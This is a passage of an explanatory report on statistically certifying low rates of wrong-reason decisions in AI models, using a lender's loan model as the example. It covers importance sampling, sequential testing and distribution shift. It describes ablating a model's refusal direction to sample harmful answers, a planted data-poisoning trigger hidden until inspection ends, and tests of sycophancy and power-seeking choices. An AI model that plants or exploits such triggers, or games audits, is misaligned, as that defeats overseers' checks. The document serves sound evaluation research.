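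They also made the simulated score worse at telling violations from acceptable items. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, and the intervals widened by up to 63%. This is reassuring for a score that is only noisy, but the simulation drew the scores of all violations from one distribution, so it included nothing like the postcode cases. The team's standard warning sign, the effective sample size (Σ*a*)²/Σ*a*², wouldn't have detected those cases either. It stayed roughly flat as the score got worse, because it is calculated from the sampling weights *a*, which carry no information about where the defects are.

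Large weights magnify false alarms too. In the lender's 900/100 sample, each low-scoring decision that the inspector wrongly flags adds 0.9 points to the estimate. When Pinterest's figures jump unexpectedly, the team reruns the labelling and sends the most influential items to human experts. The lender should likewise check flags on low-scoring decisions first.

### Altering the model

A log holds one answer per application, so it can't show how often a single prompt produces a rare answer. To estimate that rate, researchers can sample from an altered model that gives such answers more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* first measured such rates by brute force. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around the safety training, and collected 10,000 answers to each request. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 1,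 and those at 0.75 or above counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single answers came from always choosing the likeliest next token (a word or part of one). The figures in the last column may be too high, because the judge can raise false alarms and there are many chances for one among 10,000 answers.

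To avoid drawing 10,000 answers, the researchers altered each model's activations. They compared its activations on harmful and harmless requests, found a direction associated with refusing, and partly removed it. They then drew *k* answers from the altered model and estimated the original model's rate as

(1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ)

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of answer *x*ᵢ under the original and altered models, and *h* is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer with a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a thousand under the altered one counts as 0.001.

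The researchers kept the altered model close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities at every token, and sometimes by switching back to the original after the opening. Blending ensures that any answer the original could give can still be sampled, but it limits the weights less tightly than mixing in whole answers drawn from the original. With an even blend, the largest possible weight doubles with each token, reaching about a thousand after ten.

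The estimates matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. However, the comparison excluded the rarest cases, which were requests where none of 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. At a probability of one in 10,000, brute force finds only one harmful answer on average in 10,000 answers, so it is a rough standard.

The researchers also tested sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 leading questions for each. One user calls nine-to-five schedules outdated and asks the model to agree, and another asks about the mating habits of an invented octopus. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it helped most with sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

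A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to similar prompts. When Grok-3 reworded 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it went from about one in a million to 19%.

### Copying promising drafts

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and change only which half-written answers it continues. Suppose the model starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few words, two look like they might become harmful. The method replaces these two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, and thins the other 98 to 50 that share the remaining 0.98. The model continues all 100 independently, and the method repeats the sorting at later checkpoints. The estimate is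 the total weight of the finished answers that are harmful. It is correct on average even if the sorting is bad, but bad sorting makes it vary widely from run to run.

They tried it on toxic stories from a small model trained on children's tales. For one opening, the true probability was about 1.2 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples, ordinary sampling would find nothing in about 84% of runs. Three versions that sorted drafts first by the model's activations and later by a toxicity score found nothing in 3% to 9% of runs, and their averages over 40 runs were within 5% of the truth. Sorting drafts at random found nothing in 91% of runs. Even the best version was only about as precise as ordinary sampling with twice as many samples. The typical spread between its runs was larger than the probability it was estimating, so a lender who ran it once could easily be misled.

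Another of their experiments tested searches that target too narrow a defect. They set up several samplers to find strongly toxic stories, then widened the definition to include milder ones and reused the same samples. The wider definition raised the true probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. The estimate from the altered-model method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* was 58% too low, and the estimate from another method, which steers the model towards its target, was 61% too low. The weighted ensemble's errors ranged from 1% to 14%. The lender would have the same problem if it tuned a search to tone and then decided that postcodes count as well.

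Two further methods have had only small-scale tests. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, pool samples biased to different degrees. They demonstrated the method on another small story model by looking for text that is unusually hard to read. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break a rare event into a chain of more common ones, since six steps of one in ten make one in a million. They tried to estimate how often small models produce a particular token, at probabilities down to one in a billion. Importance samplers that searched through possible inputs often found none that triggered the token, and so estimated its probability as exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu note that the best method depends on which error is worse. When they penalised underestimates heavily, as a lender who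 wants a certificate should, a method that tends to overestimate could beat their own.

### From harmful answers to bad reasons

These experiments counted things that a judge or program can find from the content alone, such as a dangerous instruction or a toxic story. None counted wrong-reason decisions. The sycophancy test comes closest, since a model that agrees in order to please has a bad reason for agreeing. But its judge rated how sycophantic the answer looked, and a model can also agree with a user because the user is right.

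The difference affects the mathematics as well as the judging. In the altered-model formula, *h*(*x*) depends only on the answer. A dangerous instruction is equally dangerous whichever model wrote it, so the weights only have to correct for how often each model writes it. But both models could approve a loan in exactly the same words, citing the debt ratio, when the original may have approved it because of the debts and the altered one because of the tone. The weights can't correct for that, and testing the altered model's reasons doesn't show an inspector what the original model's reasons were.

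Weighted ensemble sampling avoids this problem because the original model writes everything. It still needs some sign, in a half-written answer or in the activations that produced it, that the model is acting for a bad reason.

Drawing logged decisions by score transfers much more easily, since choosing a decision for inspection doesn't change how the model made it. The inspector has to know the probability of every draw, keep these probabilities well above zero, and use a test that examines causes rather than text. If the lender can read the model's approval probability directly, it could compute a suspicion score with little compute by comparing that probability for a formal and an informal version of each letter. It would then run the full test, with repeated runs, only on the decisions drawn. This score would be good at finding tone defects but useless for postcode defects, so the bound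 would still have to rely on the ordinary random draws.

### Proving that a model fails

Even without weights, a biased search can prove that a model's wrong-reason rate is too high. If the inspector confirms 150 wrong-reason decisions among the lender's 100,000, the rate is at least 0.15% however they were found, so the model has certainly failed a 0.1% limit. If the same search found none, the inspector could conclude nothing about the decisions it passed over.

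Nazeri and colleagues apply this idea to a model's possible answers to one prompt. The answers form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of a branch is the product of its token probabilities. If a model opens with a certain phrase 2% of the time and follows it with something harmful 5% of those times, at least 0.1% of its answers are harmful. Each further harmful branch found raises this lower bound. Unlike a confidence bound, it can't be wrong because of sampling error. The method uses the model's activations to decide which branches to explore first, and a poor choice only weakens the bound.

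With about 1,000 tokens per test, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers in the published tables, so its lower bounds were all zero. The tree search gave positive lower bounds in nearly every test, ranging from nearly zero to about one in a million. For a question about robbing banks, the best lower bound was 1.3 in a million, while the upper bound from ordinary sampling was 10%. That lower bound refutes a claim that the model never gives a harmful answer, or does so less than once in a million times. The tree search can't certify a 1% limit, because it doesn't rule out harm in the branches it hasn't explored.

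The proof is also limited by its definition of harm. In most of these tests, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, regardless of the rest of its content. The method assumes that adding text to a harmful answer cannot make it harmless. This assumption doesn't hold when judging a model's reasons, because a model can mention an applicant's postcode and then properly disregard it.

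### Extrapolating to deployment

The methods so far estimate rates from cases that someone can sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast what will happen over far more prompts than anyone tests. For each test prompt, they measure the probability *p* that the model misbehaves, which can be informative even if every sampled answer is fine. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and assume that among the riskiest prompts the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of rarity:

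log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose one loan application in 100 scores at least −2, which means at least a 0.06% chance of a wrong-reason decision, and one in 1,000 scores at least −1.5, which means at least a 1.1% chance. On the extended line, one in 10,000 scores at least −1 (a 6.6% chance) and one in 100,000 scores at least −0.5 (19%).

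Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some support for the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. The line corresponds to one of these, and tails of other shapes bend away from it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on attempts to get Claude models to explain how to make 19 dangerous substances. In most of these tests, *p* was the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes much less computation to measure than the probability of any harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. In a second test, closer to the lender's problem, they forecast how likely a model was to choose a misaligned option, such as gaining power, in two-choice questions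 under different system prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, but 14 when no test prompt had yet pushed that probability above one half.

These forecasts mostly concern the worst prompt, or the chance of at least one failure, whereas the lender's certificate covers the average rate. A tenfold error is also far too large for a pass-or-fail limit. Jones and colleagues extended the line over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test prompts and later prompts came from the same source.

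Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can be badly wrong on real prompts. They took a sample of prompts marked as toxic from a collection of real chatbot conversations and used it to forecast the highest probability, in a larger set of such prompts, that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low, even though the larger set had only eight times as many prompts as the sample.

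They trace such errors partly to tails that aren't straight and partly to kinds of prompt that are missing from the sample. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, nobody can predict the rare scores from the common ones alone. They propose fine-tuning the model until the line fits, which cut the squared error about 60-fold in a game where users try to extract a password. This training needs large sets of scored prompts, including the rare kinds. A lender that samples 1,000 applications has a 95% chance of missing a kind that occurs once in 20,000, and the other applications may reveal nothing about how the model treats it.

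## Can inspection stop early or change course on what it finds?

Statisticians have developed rules that let inspectors stop early based on the results so far, and some that let them change what to examine next. Without such a plan, reacting to results breaks the guarantee that a fixed sample gives. This happens, for example, if an inspector stops because the first 2,000 decisions show no defect, or finds a defect at number 2,900 and carries on until the record looks good again. For a certificate on a rare defect, the rules mostly save work on bad models.

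### Why an unplanned second chance breaks the guarantee

Suppose the lender's limit is 0.1%, and the inspector finds one defect in the 2,995 decisions of the zero-failure plan. A fixed plan that allows one defect needs about 4,740 decisions, so the inspector continues to 4,740 and passes the model if no other defect appears. If a second defect appears, the inspector continues to 6,294, the number needed for a fixed plan that allows two, and so on.

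Each of these plans, if chosen in advance, would have a 5% chance of passing a model whose rate is exactly at the limit. Used one after another, they pass it 7.6% of the time with one extension, 9.4% with two and about 13% with five. An inspector who kept extending indefinitely would eventually pass every such model. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) cites the general form of this result. Someone who checks a p-value (the usual measure of evidence against a hypothesis) after every observation, and stops once it is low enough to reject the hypothesis, is certain to reject it eventually even if it is true.

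Stopping because the results look stable carries a different risk. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation once its estimate is precise or stable enough. In nine test settings, it removed 57% to 97% of about 2,000 planned trials and hardly changed the scores. But it aimed for an interval less than five percentage points wide, which can easily include both 0.1% and 1%. Pilditch warns about stopping before rare events have had time to appear, and the tool requires an interval narrower than one point when the estimated rate is below 1%. One point is still ten times the lender's limit.

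### Stopping once the verdict is settled

An inspector can always stop when the remaining inspections can't change the verdict, which statisticians call curtailment. Under the plan with 6,294 decisions and two defects allowed, the model fails at the third defect, so inspection can stop there. The verdict is the same as it would have been after all 6,294, so both risks are unchanged. Inspection stops after about 300 decisions on average for a model with a 1% defect rate, and after about 2,930 for one at the 0.1% limit. Curtailment avoids almost no inspections for a good model, because even after 6,000 clean decisions the other 294 could contain three defects.

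Curtailment distorts the estimated rate. If inspection stops at the third defect, found at decision 300, dividing defects by decisions gives 3/300, or 1%. This estimate is too high on average because the count always ends on a defect. The standard correction subtracts one from both numbers, which gives 2/299, or 0.67%.

### Taking a second sample

A double sampling plan sets the rule for taking a second sample in advance. The inspector draws a first sample and passes the lot if it contains few defects, fails it if it contains many, and draws a second sample if the count falls in between. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example for a lot of 1,000 items. Under a single plan, the inspector checks 134 items and passes the lot if they contain at most three defects. Under the double plan, the inspector checks 88 items, passes the lot with at most one defect and fails it with four or more. With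 two or three, the inspector checks 88 more and passes the lot if the two samples together contain at most four. Under either plan, a lot with 5% defects passes just under 8% of the time.

The average number of inspections under a double plan is

*n*₁ + *n*₂ × P(the first sample is inconclusive)

In a lot with 1% defects, the first sample is inconclusive about 21% of the time, so inspectors check about 106 items on average instead of 134.

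For the lender's limit of 0.1% and good rate of 0.01%, a plan with up to two samples of 3,510 decisions each works. The model passes if the first sample has no defects. If it has one or two, the inspector draws the second sample, and the model passes if the two samples together have no more than two defects. The model fails as soon as the inspector finds a third defect. The consumer's risk is just under 5% and the producer's risk is about 3%. A model at the good rate needs about 4,490 inspections on average, compared with about 6,250 under the curtailed single plan.

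In 2022, ISO published a standard for two-stage plans that also uses prior information. The user rates their trust in the lot as low, medium or high, based for instance on earlier audits, and more trust means smaller samples. In one example, a buyer of screws can tolerate 3% defects, wants 80% confidence and has medium trust. The buyer inspects 63 screws, accepts the lot if all are sound and rejects it if five or more are defective. If one to four are defective, the buyer inspects another 228 and accepts the lot if no more than eight are defective in total.

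The lender shouldn't copy these tables, because they start at a tolerance of 1% and the tolerance doesn't work like a limit rate. The standard limits the chance of a wrong verdict only for lots that are some way above or below the tolerance. By the binomial formula, a lot with exactly 3% defective screws passes the buyer's plan about half the time.

However, the standard restricts second chances outside the plan. A supplier can resubmit a failed lot only if everyone involved agrees and the buyer is satisfied that all defective items have been removed or replaced.

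### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave a method that can reach a verdict after any single inspection, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares how well two rates explain the results so far. If the inspector has found *x* defects in *n* decisions, the ratio is

Λ = (*p*₁/*p*₀)ˣ × [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ⁻ˣ

A large Λ means the results are more likely under the limit rate *p*₁ than under the good rate *p*₀. The model fails if Λ rises to (1 − β)/α and passes if Λ falls to β/(1 − α). While Λ is between these boundaries, the inspector inspects another decision. With both risks, α and β, at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19.

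For the lender's two rates, each defect multiplies Λ by 10 and each sound decision multiplies it by about 0.9991. The rest is arithmetic:

- With no defects, the model passes after 3,270 decisions.
- Each defect postpones the pass by about 2,560 decisions.
- One defect can't fail the model, because 10 is less than 19.
- Two defects within roughly the first 1,840 decisions fail it, as do three within about the first 4,400.

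*Sequential Acceptance Testing*, a set of university course notes, points out that Wald's boundaries are approximate. Λ usually jumps past 19, so the test fails fewer good models than intended. For the lender's rates, a direct calculation puts the producer's risk at about 2.3% and the consumer's risk at about 5.1%, slightly over the 5% target. Lowering the passing boundary to 1/20 keeps the consumer's risk within 5%, but the clean run then has to last 3,327 decisions.

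The table compares the average number of inspections under the three plans, when the inspector stops as soon as the verdict is settled.

| True wrong-reason rate | Single plan (6,294, two defects allowed) | Double plan (3,510 + 3,510) | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,292 | 3,510 | 3,270 |
| 0.01% | 6,250 | 4,490 | 4,160 |
| 0.04% | 5,240 | 4,790 | 5,300 |
| 0.1% | 2,930 | 2,890 | 2,480 |
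| 1% | 300 | 300 | 200 |

Wald's test does best at or beyond the two rates it was designed for. It loses its advantage between them, where neither rate fits the results much better than the other. At a rate of 0.04%, about a quarter of inspections would run past 6,294 decisions. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) therefore sets a maximum sample size before inspection starts and accounts for this limit when calculating the risks. It also forbids switching between single, double and sequential plans partway through, because the risks may change drastically if the results influence the choice of plan.

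For very good lots, ISO says sequential plans can reduce inspections by up to 85%, plans with several samples by up to 75% and double plans by up to 37%. The lender's reduction on a defect-free model is only 48%. The reduction is larger when the good rate is close to the limit, because the fixed plan then needs a very large sample. With a good rate of 0.05%, the fixed plan needs about 31,400 inspections, but a model with no defects would pass Wald's test after about 5,890.

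The order of inspection matters more in a sequential plan than with a fixed sample. An inspector who works through the log by date and stops after 3,270 decisions has examined only the start of the quarter, so the lender should shuffle the sample first. A sequential plan can also take longer even though it uses fewer inspections, because the inspector has to wait for results along the way instead of collecting them all at once. If the automated tests need little computing, running 6,294 of them overnight may be easier.

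### Confidence sequences and betting

For Wald's test, the inspector must choose two rates in advance. Confidence sequences let the inspector track the whole range of plausible rates. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a single sample size fixed in advance. If the inspector calculates a new one after every decision, the chance that at least one of them misses the true rate keeps growing. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate, so the inspector can look at any time and stop for any reason.

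One way to build a sequence is to spread the permitted error over all possible sample sizes. The *n*th interval gets an error of 6 × 0.05/(π²*n*²), so the total never exceeds 5% however long the inspection lasts. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a somewhat more efficient sequence and stops when the whole interval lies on one side of the limit. Both sequences give wide intervals because they use Hoeffding's bound, in which the width depends on the number of observations but not on how rare the defects are. By the paper's formula, certifying a 0.1% limit would take about 3.4 million decisions, even if none were defective.

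Betting gives much narrower intervals. Imagine that the inspector starts with one pound and wants to disprove the claim that the model's rate is at least *p*₁. Before each inspection, the inspector stakes a share *s* of the money on the decision being sound, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly *p*₁:

- If the decision is sound, the money is multiplied by 1 + *s* × *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁).
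- If it is defective, the money is multiplied by 1 − *s*.

Whatever the betting strategy, the inspector breaks even on average if the rate is *p*₁ and loses on average if it is higher. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, because otherwise the inspector could make an average profit by stopping there. So an inspector who passes the model on reaching £20 keeps the consumer's risk within 5%, regardless of how often they look or when they give up. To get a confidence sequence, the inspector runs a separate bet against every possible rate and keeps the rates that no bet has yet ruled out.

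The stake determines how the test treats a defect. For a 0.1% limit:

| Share staked each time | Clean decisions needed to pass | Extra decisions after each defect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | The money is gone |
| 90% | 3,327 | about 2,560 |
| 50% | 5,987 | about 1,390 |

Staking all the money on each decision reproduces the zero-failure plan exactly. The money after *n* clean decisions is 1/(1 − *p*₁)ⁿ, which reaches 20 at decision 2,995, and one defect loses all of it. Staking 90% reproduces the passing rule of Wald's test with the boundary at 1/20, because a defect leaves a tenth of the money. With smaller stakes, each defect loses less money, but the test needs more clean decisions to reach 20.

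No strategy can pass a spotless model sooner. A model at the limit produces *n* clean decisions with probability (1 − *p*₁)ⁿ, so a rule that always passes after a shorter clean run will pass that model more than 5% of the time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for AI agents attempting tasks with several milestones. It sets a minimum for the average length of the clean run, even under rules that adapt to the results or stop at random. With one milestone and one attempt, this minimum reduces to the lender's 2,995. Early stopping therefore saves effort mainly on bad models. For example, an inspector who stakes everything rejects a model with a 1% defect rate after about 100 decisions.

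### Causal tests of a model's internals

Researchers have begun to use confidence sequences in experiments that change a model's activations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies them to claims that a simplified network works in the same way as the original. Each test makes matching changes inside both networks and checks whether they still give the same answer. Fidelity is the share of tests in which they agree.

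In one experiment, Asiaee removed half the units from a layer of a network that reads handwritten digits. Betting certified at least 90% fidelity for one pruned version after 64 tests, while a sequence based on Hoeffding's bound needed 1,141. Another experiment tested the claim that 13 components of GPT-2 Small, an old language model, account for at least 90% of its ability to work out who received something in a sentence. Betting certified this after 102 runs, while the Hoeffding sequence needed 1,875. Across the experiments, betting generally reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

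These savings come from comparison with a wasteful method. Under a zero-failure plan, 29 clean tests would certify 90% fidelity for the digit network, although a version that disagrees 1% of the time would fail about a quarter of the time. The thresholds are also much looser than the lender's, since 90% fidelity allows disagreement in one test in ten. Asiaee's method limits the stake to about half the money, so it would need about 6,000 clean tests for a 0.1% limit.

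The result also depends heavily on which changes the tests make. The pruned network that needed 64 tests had an estimated fidelity of 99% when each unit had a one in ten chance of being swapped, but 69% when the chance was one in two. Certifying a score does not establish that it measures the right thing.

### Auditors who follow their suspicions

An inspector may want to change which decisions to examine as well as when to stop. After finding three defects involving self-employed applicants, for example, an inspector would naturally look at more self-employed applicants. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple average of such results can be wrong however many cases are audited, because the audited cases aren't typical. The paper's remedy combines confidence sequences with the weights used in importance sampling.

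Following suspicions this way can greatly reduce the number of reviews needed for an estimate. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, audited 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya and directed experts towards the groups of records where the answer was most uncertain. They typically needed 603 reviews to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier sequence. But that margin is 20 times the lender's limit, and importance weights don't reduce the number of clean inspections needed for a certificate.

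Zhou and colleagues set the overall average aside and ask whether the model has a *failure mode*, which they define as a subgroup that makes up at least 5% of inputs and on which accuracy falls below a threshold. The auditor can choose any subgroup at any time, draw a case from it and bet on the result. Two opposing hypotheses are on trial:

- **The model's hypothesis:** there is no failure mode.
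- **The auditor's hypothesis:** within a set budget, the auditor's search will settle on a failure mode.

Evidence against the model's hypothesis means that the model fails. Evidence against the auditor's means that the model passes this particular audit.

An auditor can establish a failure with very few cases. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the auditor suspects that the model is right only 60% of the time on graduate chemistry. If the auditor bets on 60%, each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.4/0.15, or about 2.7, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.85, or about 0.7. If the suspicion is correct, the money reaches 20 after roughly 16 questions. In simulations with science questions, an auditor who already knew the location of the failure mode needed 15 to 25 questions.

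Zhou and colleagues also tested a language-model pipeline that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given each category's accuracy.

A pass is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find a failure mode with the next few cases. Even after the budget runs out, a pass certifies the model only if the auditor would have found any failure mode that existed. Auditors who followed plans fixed in advance often passed models that had a failure mode.

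Even a perfect auditor of this kind would be little help to the lender in checking a limit of 0.1%. The smallest failure mode in the science test covers 5% of inputs and has an error rate above 15%, so it produces errors on more than 0.75% of all inputs. A model that makes wrong-reason decisions on 0.7% of inputs, seven times the limit, can't have a failure mode of that size and should pass. Inspection also can't stop quickly when rates are this low. Proving that a model's rate is above 0.1% when it is really 0.2% takes about 7,700 random decisions on average, even if the inspector bets on exactly the right rate.

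### Monitoring many lots at once

The supplier with 40 lenders could run a separate bet for each customer as decisions come in, this time betting that the model's rate is above the limit. It would then have 40 sums of money to watch. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compare ways of combining such bets into one alarm that something is wrong somewhere. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the choices are:

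- raise the alarm when any customer's money reaches 40 × 20, or £800 (the Bonferroni correction)
- raise it when the average over all customers reaches £20
- multiply the 40 sums together and raise it when the product reaches 20.

Suppose every customer's bet has grown to £1.10. The largest sum and the average are both £1.10, but the product is about 45, so only the product rule raises the alarm. If instead one customer's bet has reached £900 and the others have shrunk to 90p, the average is about £23 and the product about 15, so the Bonferroni and average rules raise the alarm but the product rule doesn't. Bharti and colleagues prove that a test balancing these strengths is about as fast as Bonferroni when few streams are bad, and much faster when many are.

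The product rule is valid only if the customers' results are independent, but the average doesn't require this. A supplier that sends all its customers the same model update can't assume independence, so the average is the safer choice. None of the three rules can certify a customer, because a long period without an alarm may only mean that the supplier has seen too few decisions.

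## Does the bound still hold when the inputs or the model change?

A certificate covers only the lot the inspector sampled from. Suppose 2,995 clean inspections certify a 0.1% limit for this quarter's 100,000 loan decisions. The lender probably cares more about next quarter, when the applicants will be different and the model may have changed. Extending the certificate to those decisions requires an assumption about how much has changed, and even modest changes can push the rate of wrong-reason decisions above a limit as low as 0.1%.

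### Two bounds for a new mix of applications

Suppose the model stays the same and only the mix of applications changes. Let *P*(*x*) be the old share of applications of kind *x*, *Q*(*x*) the new share, and *d*(*x*) the probability that the model decides such an application for a bad reason. The old rate is Σ *P*(*x*)*d*(*x*) and the new one is Σ *Q*(*x*)*d*(*x*). If no kind becomes more than *M* times as common, *Q*(*x*) is at most *M* × *P*(*x*) for every kind, so

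Σ *Q*(*x*)*d*(*x*) ≤ *M* × Σ *P*(*x*)*d*(*x*)

The new rate is therefore at most *M* times the old one. Suppose self-employed applicants make up 2% of the traffic. A certified limit of 0.1% allows a wrong-reason rate of 5% among them, provided the model decides everyone else's applications soundly, because 2% of 5% is 0.1%. If the lender then advertises to the self-employed and their share grows to 40%, the overall rate can reach 2%. Both their share and the overall rate grow 20-fold, so this example reaches the bound exactly. To keep the new rate below 0.1% through any 20-fold shift, the lender would have needed to certify a limit of 0.005% at the start, which takes about 60,000 clean inspections.

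The same arithmetic gives a guarantee for subgroups that nobody has defined. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, study the worst average loss over all subgroups that make up at least a share α of the traffic. Their formula implies that the rate in any such subgroup is at most 1/α times the overall rate. A lender who wants the rate to stay below 1% in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of traffic can certify that the overall rate is below 0.05%, which takes 5,990 clean inspections. This covers all those subgroups at once, without a correction for multiple claims. Li and colleagues also estimate the worst subgroup from data, which can give a much lower figure but requires first choosing the attributes that might define it, such as age and income.

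Another bound uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the shares that the old and new mixes give to any set of applications. The change in the rate is Σ [*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)]*d*(*x*). Since *d*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest if the model always fails on the kinds that became more common and never on the others. It then equals the total variation distance, so

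new rate ≤ old rate + total variation distance

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) proves a version of this for the false alarms of a detector of AI-written text.

For a small limit, the added distance is usually much larger than the certified rate. When the self-employed grow from 2% to 40% of applicants, the distance is 38 percentage points, so the bound is 38.1%, compared with 2% from the ratio. Even if only 1% of the traffic moves from one kind of application to another, the bound rises to 1.1%, eleven times the limit. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) also describes the distance as difficult to estimate from finite samples, and *Two Conformal Constructions* warns that a small sample of new traffic can't certify it without further assumptions.

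### Cues that stop matching the right reason

Spurious cues are especially vulnerable to such changes because they often agree with the right reason at the time of inspection. Suppose the model decides 100 of the lender's 100,000 applications on tone. This quarter, formal letters mostly come from applicants with sound finances, so 95 of the 100 verdicts are correct. Next quarter, applicants start using chatbots to write their letters, and tone no longer indicates anything about their finances. The model still decides 100 applications on tone, but if half of those applicants deserve a loan, about 50 of the verdicts are now wrong, up from 5. The certificate still holds because the wrong-reason rate is still 0.1%.

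Inspection can also miss bad reasons when the cue and the proper reason lead to the same answer. A method that detects a bad reason only through a wrong answer would have caught at most five of the 100 tone decisions in the first quarter, a sensitivity of at most 5%. A lender who had measured its sensitivity on cases where tone and finances conflict would have assumed a much higher figure. Changing the tone of the letter and rerunning the application avoids this weakness, because the tone changes while the finances stay the same.

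### New inputs, triggers and determined users

The ratio bound fails for a kind of application that was absent from the old traffic, because any new share is infinitely many times zero. If new kinds make up a share ε of the traffic and the rest keeps its old mix, the most the lender can claim is

new rate ≤ ε + (1 − ε) × old rate

If the certified bound is 0.1%, a new type of loan that makes up 0.5% of applications raises it to about 0.6%. The lender could have people decide these applications until an inspector has sampled enough of them.

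A rare trigger is harder to notice. Suppose the model approves any application that contains a certain phrase, and the phrase occurs once in 100,000 applications. A random sample of 2,995 applications has a 97% chance of missing it. The resulting certificate is correct, since the trigger causes a wrong-reason rate of only 0.001%. But if the phrase is added to a popular letter template and then appears in one application in ten, the rate rises to about 10%. Someone who tampers with the training data could plant such a trigger and keep the phrase out of the traffic until the inspection is over.

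Users can cause the same shift by looking for weaknesses. A broker who earns a commission on each approval has a reason to try different letters, keep the wording that works and use it for every client. The certificate describes applicants who mostly weren't trying to exploit the model, so a rate of 0.1% among them is compatible with a rate near 100% among the broker's clients. Forecasts that extrapolate from a test to larger numbers of queries don't solve this, because they assume the later queries come from the same source. The lender can hire people to attack the model before release and limit how often someone may resubmit an application. But if the attackers find nothing, that doesn't bound what a more persistent broker might find.

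### When the model changes

Both transfer bounds assume that the model treats each kind of application as it did before. After an update, the most that elementary logic offers is

new rate ≤ old rate + share of decisions whose grounds changed

The lender can easily run old applications through both versions and count the verdicts that differ. But a model can reach the same verdict for different reasons, so the share of changed verdicts may be far below the share of decisions whose reasons changed, which the formula requires.

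A lender who rents a model may not know that it has changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) made 248,400 calls over 13 months to models from five companies, asking them whether and how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of four models audited in September 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Facchini sent it identical prompts, and the overall pattern of nine measured effects had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names disappeared.

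The evidence for a silent change is fairly good but not conclusive, because no single effect passed the study's strictest test and the 2025 run didn't record which model had answered. A repeat five weeks after the second audit found almost the same university effect, 0.38, which suggests ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the fall.

Replacing a model changed more. All four successors differed from their predecessors, although three of these comparisons also span a year. DeepSeek's old model favoured founders from elite universities mainly by giving them more money, and its successor did so mainly by funding them more often. The gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in amounts among funded founders fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. Anyone rechecking only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

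The advantage for elite universities still appeared in all 16 runs. Facchini doesn't claim that it is unfair, and concludes that a bias can persist across a class of models while the evidence about any one of them goes out of date. For the lender, an old inspection is therefore a good guide to which biases to test for, but not to their rates. The lender also can't rely on the companies to tell it when to inspect again, because their notice periods for changes ranged from zero to six months. New York City, by comparison, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

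### Repairing the defects and retesting

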